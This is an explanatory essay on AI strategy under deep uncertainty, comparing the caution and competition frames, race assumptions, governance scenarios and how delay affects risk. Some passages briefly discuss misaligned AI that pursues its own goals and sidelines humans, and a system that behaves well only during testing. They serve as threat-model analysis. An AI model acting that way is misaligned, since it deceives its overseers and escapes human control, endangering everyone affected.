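# Weighing Competing Strategic Frames for AI Under Deep Uncertainty

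## The caution frame, the competition frame and deep uncertainty

A strategic frame is a simplified account of what the main danger is, what matters most and which actions follow. Two frames are common in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who take the *caution frame* think that the worst outcomes come from developing AI too fast or recklessly, so care and coordination matter most. People who take the *competition frame* think it matters most which country or company has advanced AI first. Governments, companies and funders have to act before anyone knows which group is closer to the truth, and they have too little evidence to assign reliable probabilities. Analysts who advise on climate policy and water supply have worked on the same problem for more than two decades, under the name "decision making under deep uncertainty".

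On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, proposed that the United States slow its leading AI developers by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for such a law, including speed limits meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without people. The law would also block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei uses the term pacing for holding capabilities to the pace of safety work. The alternative, developing at full speed, is racing.

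Three days later, by contrast, President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The White House has said that the law will make room for more data centres, where developers train and run AI. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026), he presented it as a way to help the country compete with China. In September, he had already rejected a slowdown. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump treats AI leadership as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that America stays ahead.

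A country could in principle build the data centres and also hold back what developers train in them, but the reasons for the two measures conflict, and supporters of each think the other does harm. People who fear haste want more time for safety research before the next generation of models, and they think faster construction would shorten that time. People who fear a Chinese lead think a slowdown would help Chinese companies, which could then overtake American ones, an argument that opponents make in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

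The choice between the caution and competition frames is still open. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what legislation will follow.

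### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, named the caution and competition frames in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He started from the view that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably arrive within decades and set off an explosion in productivity, and asked what people should do about it.

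His case for caution begins with a ranking of the ways this transition could go. He ranked misaligned AI worst, meaning systems that pursue their own objectives and sideline humans or drive them extinct. He considered what he called adversarial technological maturity slightly better, though still very bad. In that scenario, several countries or coalitions already have the advanced technology and race to outgrow one another, which could lead to war or the permanent rule of one regime. He ranked the outcome higher if countries see this coming and negotiate limits, and highest if the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out what future they want.

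The top of that list differs from the bottom in time and trust, and the recommended actions follow from that difference. Karnofsky suggested building cooperation between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, the international conference aimed at reducing the risk of military conflict. He also suggested discouraging governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and encouraging AI companies to consider the consequences of their work before publishing it or scaling it up.

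People in the competition frame worry about who makes the decisions. If one country develops the technology first, its government could decide whether and how to regulate a flood of new inventions, and the heads of the leading companies would have unusual influence over those decisions. An authoritarian government might entrench itself permanently. So people in this frame favour more investment in AI in less authoritarian countries, and they want to speed up the companies whose leaders seem likely to choose wisely. Karnofsky was uneasy about assuming that anyone can tell in advance who will choose wisely. When asked which governments would be least likely to use the technology to entrench their own group, he had no answer he felt great about.

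*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. How much a developer gains from winning a race to advanced AI depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first can probably use it effectively, so it matters enormously who comes first. If it is hard and the winner has rushed, the system won't serve anyone's purposes, including the winner's.

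A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. The competition frame has its highest stakes if AI can produce such a lead, but whether it can is disputed. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) covers a paper in which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two AI executives argue that rivals would use cyberattacks or sabotage to disable a project close to achieving one. Experts at the research organisation RAND found this optimistic because cloud computing leaves few central sites to disable and outsiders would struggle to tell how far along a software project was.

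Karnofsky wrote that he put "serious weight on both frames". He saw a case for caution because the two outcomes he ranked lowest seemed to him far worse than the others and had a real chance of happening, and he worried that people would overrate competition by default. Yet he granted that who leads could matter enormously. He also thought the frames were less distinct than their labels suggest, since someone whose main fear is misaligned AI might want to move fast now so that one country gains a clear enough lead to be careful later.

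Karnofsky could not say how much weight each frame deserved. The difficulty of alignment is a *crux*, a question whose answer would change which action someone favours, and informed people disagreed widely about it. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and the rest were spread out in between. In a more detailed private survey, estimates of the chance of doom from this sort of cause before 2070 ranged from under 1% to over 50%. These small, unrepresentative samples are weak evidence about the true risk, but they show that specialists still disagreed after years of thinking about the question.

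Even if the alignment question had been settled, Karnofsky would still have had other open questions, such as whether transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years or much later, whether capabilities would jump or improve gradually, and whether governments or private companies should be in charge. But he listed some actions that seemed helpful regardless, including alignment research.

### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

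Much everyday planning deals with risks that can be calculated. Suppose an insurer has long records showing that one house in 500 burns down each year and the average fire costs $200,000 (invented figures). The expected cost is $200,000 divided by 500, or $400 per house per year. The insurer charges somewhat more than that and makes money over thousands of policies, without knowing which houses will burn. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished this calculable risk from true uncertainty.

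Deep uncertainty is further still from the insurer's position. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model that describes how the main forces in a situation affect one another
- the probabilities to put on the key variables in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

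All of these apply to the proposed American slowdown. People disagree about the model, since some expect Chinese developers to keep their pace if American ones slow down and others expect them to slow down too. The probability estimates in the surveys Karnofsky cited differ widely. People also have no agreed scale for comparing the permanent rule of a dictatorship with the loss of human control over AI.

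Planners often overlook uncertainty about the model itself. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most forecasters of its passenger traffic left out low-cost airlines and the way ferry companies would change their prices. Twenty years later, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. More precise figures for the factors in their models would not have corrected for the missing competition.

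The words "cannot agree" also mean that uncertainty can be deep even when every party feels sure, as long as the parties disagree. An article reposted by the DMDU Society (2017), the field's professional association, lists three sources of deep uncertainty: complex systems are hard to predict, they keep changing, and stakeholders have different perspectives on what the system is and which problem needs solving. The third source more or less describes competing frames. An American official who sees a contest with China and a researcher who sees an unsolved engineering problem are answering different questions, so an average of their probabilities might not mean anything.

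This is a problem for the usual kind of expert advice, in which analysts predict what will happen and then work out the best response. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions under such conditions. He recommends that experts use several models at once, look for choices that hold up across them and keep learning. Even under deep uncertainty, people can list plausible futures and the outcomes they care about, and some of the relevant quantities are fairly well known. How far Chinese developers trail American ones, for instance, seems much less uncertain than how hard alignment is.

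### What it means to give a frame weight

"Weight" in a phrase like Karnofsky's can refer to at least three different things.

It can mean *credence*, the probability a person assigns to a claim. The survey respondent who answered "more than 95%" was reporting a credence.

It can mean a *share* of a budget or an effort. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, with more than 100 other staff to follow. This raised the share of the company's labour devoted to caution.

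A frame's weight can also mean its say, the voting or bargaining power it gets in a joint decision. According to UA.News, the law Amodei proposes would let a regulator ban the release of a model it judged too dangerous. Officials with a duty of caution would then have a veto, however small their budget.

These three can easily differ. Someone with a credence of 20% that alignment is hard might still give alignment research half of a budget, because the stakes are high and few others fund it. A coalition might give its most worried member a veto even though the other members think the worry is probably wrong. Karnofsky's phrase is ambiguous. He then said he was unsure which frame was "more important and helpful", which sounds closest to credence, but judging how helpful a frame is differs from estimating the probability that a claim is true.

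### What a frame contains

It is hard to assign a credence to a whole frame, because a frame usually combines a factual hypothesis, a value judgement and a habit of attention, and each has to be weighed differently.

One factual hypothesis in the competition frame, that a country which slows down will lose its lead, can be tested against evidence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to do this. It puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They follow closely partly by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies kept building but held each new model back for an extra six months of safety testing, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of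 new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power that American companies may use would reduce their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are rough and come with caveats, but better data can correct them. Delaying releases is also a weaker measure than pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. Still, a reader in the competition frame who accepted the estimates could support some forms of slowdown while caring just as much about staying ahead.

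Better data, such as a count of Chinese chips, would do much less to settle the value judgement about which futures are worse. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome but allowed that some versions of adversarial technological maturity could be worse, for example if people who deliberately inflict suffering gained power. Argument can shift people's values to some extent. Where it fails and they still have to act together, they need a compromise each can accept.

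People in the caution frame ask how and when AI gets built, and people in the competition frame ask who builds it. These habits of attention are neither true nor false, so there is no point in assigning either one a probability such as 40%. Planners need to check that they haven't overlooked anything important. In the slowdown debate, smaller AI companies have raised a concern that someone thinking only about misalignment and China could easily miss. According to WKAR, David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told reporters that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. He has an interest in the matter, since he estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. Once planners are aware of this concern, they can ask how likely it is and how much it matters, as they would for any other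 consequence.

Taking a position apart like this can show what a disagreement is about. Amodei opposes a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants more caution than Amodei does, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks and the worry about China is manageable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he repeated a request from another writer, Scott Alexander, that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, so that no rival could pull ahead. If Amodei said yes, his opposition would rest on the fear of being overtaken, and evidence about China's position could change his mind. If he said no, as Mowshowitz expects, the two men would be arguing about how safe AI can be made and what its benefits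 are worth, and no finding about China would settle that.

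## Should AI strategy be reduced to a few frames?

Amodei wants American developers to slow down, and he also wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. Classifying his position as either caution or competition leaves out one of these aims. Writers who found two frames too few have proposed sets of three, four and fifteen. Longer lists take more time to work through, which is worthwhile only if they would change what people do.

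### Three doctrines, four scenarios, fifteen perspectives

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts' published statements into three doctrines. People who hold the *dominance* doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest people at everything, to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader could then use its systems to design weapons and defences that rivals cannot counter, perhaps including a missile shield that neutralises their nuclear deterrent.

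People who hold the *extinction* doctrine mostly accept this account of speed and power, but they think someone will build such a system before anyone knows how to control it. People who hold the *replacement* doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work humans do now, without letting one state dominate the others or ending civilisation.

The extinction doctrine is close to the caution frame. But the competition frame covers both the dominance doctrine and much of the replacement doctrine, since someone who expects only a large new industry may still want their own country to lead it. These two kinds of competitor can want opposite things, as American policy on chip exports shows. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), officials under President Biden restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because they worried about artificial general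 intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. They believed whoever reached it first would have an irreversible lead.

Several of President Trump's officials and advisers did not expect AGI soon. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Both administrations said they were in a race with China, so knowing only that an official was in the competition frame was not enough to predict which chip policy that official would support.

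In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher sorted possible futures instead of beliefs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development. In their *Off Switch and Halt* scenario, governments build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and eventually agree to use them. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development everywhere. *Light-Touch* leaves private companies in charge with little interference. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to attack them, much as Schmidt and his co-authors proposed. Barnett and Scher rated each scenario on four risks, including "bad lock-in", which means something like a permanent global dictatorship.

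| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

People in the caution frame want AI to advance slowly, which it would under either an agreed halt or mutual threats of sabotage. But Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war low under the halt and high under the threats. Racing could also take two forms, a government project or competition between private companies. Barnett and Scher think the government project would be better at keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but would make war and permanent dictatorship more likely.

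These ratings are the two writers' opinions. They regard human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence soon, so they were bound to rate a halt best on loss of control. Their ratings for war and misuse depend less on that belief, and these ratings distinguish the two slow futures from each other and the two fast ones from each other.

*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) has the longest list, with fifteen entries. The last, "Perspective X", is a placeholder for a perspective Maas had not thought of. His *Partisan* perspective, backing one competitor in the AI race and helping it win safely, is close to the competition frame. *Containing*, coordinating to delay advanced AI or never build it, is a strict form of caution.

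Most of the other rows describe ways to get a good result. Some would prepare for a single make-or-break attempt to align the first AGI, while others would improve alignment tools on existing systems and spread them widely. Some would start a joint international programme that shares the benefits and removes the reason to race. Others would write laws now for future AI, or keep today's institutions flexible enough to change later.

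Three of Maas's rows describe reasons not to take a side yet. People who hold the *Exploratory* perspective think we know too little to act safely and should do research first. Those who hold the *Skeptical* perspective would wait and see, and those who hold the *Prioritarian* one would work on other threats to humanity that seem more certain or more pressing. Someone who can choose only between caution and competition can't give any of these answers.

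The longer sets cover different subjects from Karnofsky's pair, so they are not simply finer versions of it. His frames are about what to worry about, Amadori and colleagues' doctrines are about what will happen, Barnett and Scher's scenarios are about what governments will do, and most of Maas's perspectives are plans. A planner might need one set to understand a disagreement and another to decide what to do about it.

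### AI as normal technology

The caution and competition frames both assume that the future depends on who builds the most capable AI and whether they keep control of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that turning a method into products and getting organisations to change how they work takes longer than inventing it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise factory productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

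Those usage figures are old by AI standards, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because better models do not by themselves reorganise a hospital or a law firm.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country gains little from building a model first when its companies are slow to use it. They also doubt that countries will race each other into carelessness, because accidents from a careless product mostly harm people where it is deployed. They think AI should be compared to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. However, they leave military AI out of this argument, a large omission for anyone whose main worry is China.

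The caution frame loses urgency too. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They expect organisations to try AI systems on less important work before trusting them with consequential decisions, so a system that misread its instructions would fail early. A system that behaved well only during testing would be harder to catch, and they treat that as an engineering problem. They worry more about inequality, lost jobs, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

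This view doesn't fit well in any of the larger sets. The replacement doctrine comes closest, but Amadori and colleagues also put essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, under that doctrine, and both men foresee AI doing most jobs. Maas's sceptics are also a poor match, because they would wait and see, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to start making society more resilient now.

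### The case for a short list

Beliefs about AI tend to go together. People who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years usually also expect it to upset the military balance, so a planner who knows one of a person's beliefs can often guess the others. Amadori and colleagues thought the statements they collected fell naturally into three groups.

Short lists also make it easier to see which questions a disagreement depends on. A reader can sort the three doctrines by asking only whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the balance between states and, if so, whether its builders will be able to control it. People in the dominance and extinction camps agree that AI will become that powerful but disagree about whether it can be controlled, so an official torn between them knows to investigate control.

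Maas's fifteen perspectives can't be sorted by any such pair of questions. He tried placing them in a table by how optimistic each was about technology and about governance. One reader objected that the table made it look as if each combination of views led to a single strategy, and Maas agreed that the format had drawbacks.

People also have to decide eventually, and a minister with an hour to spare is unlikely to compare fifteen positions first. Another of Maas's readers doubted that one person could hold more than two neighbouring positions at once, though that is only an impression.

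Individual people do mix beliefs from different bundles. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines: for his case for export controls, his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe (including deliberate misuse), and his essay on AI's benefits. They acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way, and that some people who fear extinction accept much of the dominance doctrine's account of superpower rivalry. These people fear extinction more because of that rivalry, since rivals cut corners on safety.

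### What a short list hides

The dangers behind the two frames can be real at the same time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a racing country runs three risks: a rival may overtake it anyway, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether.

Faster military AI raises the risk of war by leaving less time to think in a crisis and making it more tempting to let software decide on a nuclear launch. Poor information also raises the risk, because governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two sides might each go to war expecting to win. A government might also strike first if it thought a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues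 reply that a mistaken fear could be enough to start a war.

Choosing a frame first can distort a decision by ruling out a compromise before the government has compared any options. Suppose a government can race, pace or halt, and scores each option from 0 to 100. If alignment is hard, racing scores 0, pacing 30 and halting 50. If a rival's lead is dangerous, racing scores 100, pacing 80 and halting 40. A government that had settled on the caution frame would halt, and one that had settled on the competition frame would race. Neither would pace, although pacing comes second in both situations.

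Choosing a frame may not determine which policy to pursue either. American chip policy changed direction while officials kept using the competition frame, and someone using the caution frame could support a treaty or a sabotage programme.

Reducing AI strategy to a few frames can also hide a third position. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, but they would weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as governments do with medicines or cars. They object to the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and they think ideas about AI spread too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had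 a similar model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. Their argument is weakest if AI systems begin to improve themselves, since a lead might then grow faster than knowledge leaks to rivals. They answer that research usually has diminishing returns and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI systems that do most of the research.

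Labels can also divide people into camps. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people who doubted the catastrophic risks came together as a group in 2024, largely through the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. They don't expect evidence to dissolve the camps. They also say they aim partly to put the normal-technology view on a firmer intellectual footing, so a third frame could easily create another camp.

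Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against compromising between worldviews. Limiting who may build powerful AI might contain a superintelligence, but it would leave the market to fewer companies. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but if superintelligence is possible, open release could put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control. These conflicts are a good reason to distrust some compromises, but not all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves welcome compromise on research funding.

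### Listing actions instead of perspectives

One of Maas's readers agreed with ten of the perspectives but thought he was listing the wrong thing. The reader saw them as ways to make the future go better, most of which people should pursue together, and rewrote Maas's table as a list of actions, such as promoting alignment, improving governance, lengthening the leading developer's lead while making that developer wiser, and coordinating to slow the growth of capabilities. When someone else suggested giving each perspective a probability and dividing resources accordingly, the reader asked, "probabilities of what?" The question has no good answer, because plans and habits of attention are neither true nor false.

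Maas accepted much of this. He agreed that people can combine perspectives, thought a portfolio was probably better than a single approach while so much remained uncertain, and conceded that the word "perspective" made it sound as if everyone had to pick one.

But he pointed out that some of the actions conflict. People who want laws designed for future AI should talk openly with policymakers about AGI, while people who hope to set good precedents with today's rules might prefer not to bring it up. Backing one developer as a champion makes it harder to bring all the developers into a joint programme. He added that spreading effort widely makes less sense once someone is confident in a particular scenario, and he outlined when he would switch.

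Two aims on the reader's list, slowing capabilities and lengthening the leader's lead, can conflict. Both are possible if rivals slow down more than the leader does, but if the leader slows down alone, its lead shrinks. A plain list is enough for actions that don't conflict, but a planner who has to give up one of these aims needs to know what each is for, which is a question about frames.

### Whether a two-way choice favours competition

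In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expected people to drift towards the competition frame for several bad reasons. Helping good guys beat bad guys is more stirring than helping everyone avoid a disaster that nobody intended, and people are too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a company's or a country's AI is exciting and pays well. Falling behind a frightening rival is easy to imagine, while misaligned AI sounds like science fiction.

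In a later essay, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky described how a warning about AI can backfire. People who hear that AI could be enormously powerful, and dangerous if built carelessly, may understand the power more easily than the danger and rush to make sure the right people build it first. He wrote that governments worried him most and that he had seen this happen several times, but he gave no examples that readers could check.

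The largest attempt to measure how common such frames are dates from 2021, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, reported on a search of more than seven million articles published from 2012 to 2020. It looked for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. In 2015, killer robots were almost as common as competition, but by 2020 competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. General news outlets had converged on the competition frame, while specialist ones such as *Foreign Affairs* had become more varied. Yet more than 95% of articles described what AI companies were doing without using any of the four frames.

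These counts fit Karnofsky's prediction, but they are a poor test of it. None of CSET's frames is the caution frame, since its "killer robots" frame is about weapons. *Mainframes*, an earlier CSET paper, defined competition broadly enough to include rivalry between companies and articles criticising the idea of a race. In its smaller sample of just over 4,000 articles from three outlets, competition's share of AI coverage had already peaked in 2015. Counts also cannot show that writers overrate competition, since they might mention it often simply because there is a lot of it.

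Newer evidence is mostly about who uses the frame. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a close reading of the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI. Industry witnesses connected light regulation with American values and warned against copying China's approach, and several senators then made similar points. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) covers what companies told the White House when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle.

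According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Politicians of both parties also talk this way. Arbel and Tokson quote Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it rather than by regulating as Europe does, and Democrat Chuck Schumer, who warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

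Showing that these people *over*rate competition requires comparing the story with what China is doing. Transformer found no mention of AGI in AI+, the Chinese government's main AI plan, which is about spreading AI through industry. In its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, China says only that it will explore ways of developing general AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a longer version of Amadori and colleagues' paper, quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the real race is mostly between American companies. He also co-authored the study behind Transformer's article, so these are not independent findings.

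Published plans can leave things out, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Even so, the plans are better evidence than any article count that some people in Washington overrate competition.

It still doesn't show that offering people two frames causes the problem. An experiment could test this by giving some officials two frames and others five, then comparing their recommendations, but none of these studies did that. The public, at least, doesn't seem to reject caution. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it was substantial even in South Africa and India, where it was lowest. Political ideology made no clear difference. Someone can want regulation and still want their country to win, so this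 is only weak evidence against Karnofsky's claim.

The race story is very common among American officials and AI companies, and companies that benefit from it have worked hard to spread it. Karnofsky's explanation was instead mostly about what people find exciting or easy to imagine. A longer list of frames might help if he is right, but it won't do much if lobbying is the main cause. In that case, officials would do better to ask who gains from each claim they hear.

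### Whether caution serves the leading companies

Critics of caution say that rules limiting who may build powerful AI protect the companies already building it, a complaint Bellamy made about a freeze. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if licences and bans on open models left only a few developers, many products would depend on the same model, and one flaw could expose them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that only the developers' own researchers would have the access that serious safety research needs.

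The caution frame also has money behind it. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky helped to run, supported CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. So some of the most detailed evidence on the race story, including CSET's counts, comes from organisations that have taken money from a funder worried about AI catastrophe. The counts could still be right, but these organisations had less reason to look as closely at the people who promote caution.

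If cautious rules reliably helped large AI companies, though, those companies and their investors would lobby for them, and many have lobbied against them. SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would let China take the lead. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the race with China and campaigned against state AI laws. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million for candidates who favour the industry. At the Senate hearings, Altman cited the interests of small businesses in his case for light regulation, so concern about small companies has been useful to OpenAI.

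The charge has more force now than it did during the fight over SB 1047, because by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves calling for a slowdown. How true it is depends on the measure. A freeze would help whoever is ahead, and so would a cap on the number of developers, but a testing requirement for only the most powerful models would fall mainly on the leaders. So a government that wants to slow AI down should check how each measure treats newcomers. But we can't infer how hard alignment is from the fact that a company profits from caution.

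### When to add a frame

A planner can decide how many frames to use by checking whether each new one could change the chosen action. The planner starts with the decision and the options, then asks what someone who fully believed the new frame would recommend. If a frame already on the list leads to the same recommendation, the planner can leave the new one out.

Whether to reduce AI strategy to a few frames depends on the decision at hand. An official working on chip exports needs to separate people who expect total dominance from those who expect ordinary commercial rivalry, because the two groups favour opposite policies. A foundation choosing between two alignment research projects probably doesn't need to. Maas's distinction between writing laws for future AI and setting precedents with today's rules matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to mention AGI when briefing a minister,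 but much less to a company scheduling its next training run.

The test can give the wrong answer if the list of options is too short. In the invented example, suppose the government adds a third situation in which AI is a normal technology, and thinks racing, pacing and halting would all score about the same there. If its relative confidence in the other two situations stays the same, the options' ranking by average score won't change, so the new frame seems useless. But someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would probably ask for a different option, such as money to help hospitals and schools use AI well. If the government could spend its budget on that instead, the new frame could change its choice.

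Before scoring anything, it is therefore worth asking people in each frame what they would do. One reader of Maas's list came to a similar conclusion. The reader first asked which perspectives were true, but found it more useful to adopt each one in turn and see what ideas came up.

Maas's blank row, "Perspective X", can never pass the test because nobody can say what it would recommend. But it takes up only one line and reminds planners that their list may be incomplete. Such a reminder could have helped the Channel Tunnel's traffic forecasters, who did not anticipate low-cost airlines.

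## From frames to assumptions, outcomes and probabilities

Few planners fully believe a single frame. Someone torn between caution and competition can break each frame into the key questions it depends on, estimate how likely each answer is, and work out how well each policy would do if that answer were true. The estimates will be rough, but they can show which disagreements would change the choice of policy.

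### What each frame assumes

The case for racing usually rests on four assumptions, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other country is racing to AGI or is likely to start.

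All four assumptions have to hold, so the case can be weaker than any one of them. If someone gives each assumption a probability of 80% and treats them as independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They probably aren't independent. For instance, if AI can speed up its own development, AGI is more likely to arrive soon and to give its owner a lasting lead, so the combined probability should be somewhat higher than 41%. The case for slowing down also depends on several assumptions: alignment has to be hard, developers have to be unlikely to solve it at their present speed, and extra time has to help.

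To estimate how likely it is that alignment is hard, we first need to define "hard". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a *safety range*, the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely, and a *capability frontier*, the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. The developer is safe as long as its safety range stays ahead of its capability frontier. For the choice between racing and pacing, alignment is hard if working at full speed would push the developer's capability frontier past its safety range. Two researchers could therefore agree about every technical problem and still disagree about whether alignment is hard if they imagine different schedules.

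The model also shows why racing can make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling too far behind.

Many supporters of racing seem to imagine that reaching some level of AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below that level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the distance between competitors may matter more. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the American lead of six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimated would be decisive only if it grew a lot.

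A lead could grow if AI systems keep finding better ways to train their successors. It could also disappear suddenly if a well-resourced state stole the leading company's models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies could not prevent such a theft. A lead in software might take years to become a military one, because factories would have to make large numbers of drones and other weapons. Researchers can study theft, factory output and the pace of AI research separately, which is easier than estimating the chance of world domination directly.

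What a slowdown achieves depends on whether rivals would race anyway. If they would, a country that slows down gives up its lead, and the world may be no safer. But a country that races when its rivals would have slowed down too helps create the danger it fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that an opponent is certain to race.

A rival's decision to race is also weak evidence that it thinks AI is safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build AGI. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

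### Whether waiting lowers the risk

Slowing down can be dangerous even if no rival takes advantage of it, because people live with existing dangers for longer. Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. *State risk* comes from having a capability and builds up over time. An AI system in use might act against its developers' intentions in any month, so more months mean more risk. *Step risk*, also called transition risk, comes from moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far developers advance, and going slowly reduces it only if they learn something on the way.

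Some invented figures show how these combine. Suppose an AI system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe for each month it is in use, and training its successor carries a one-off risk of 20%. A developer that trains the successor after six months runs a total risk of about 25%. If it waits twelve months and learns nothing, the total rises to about 29%, because training is just as dangerous and the old system has been in use for longer. If it uses the extra time to halve the training risk, the total falls to about 20%.

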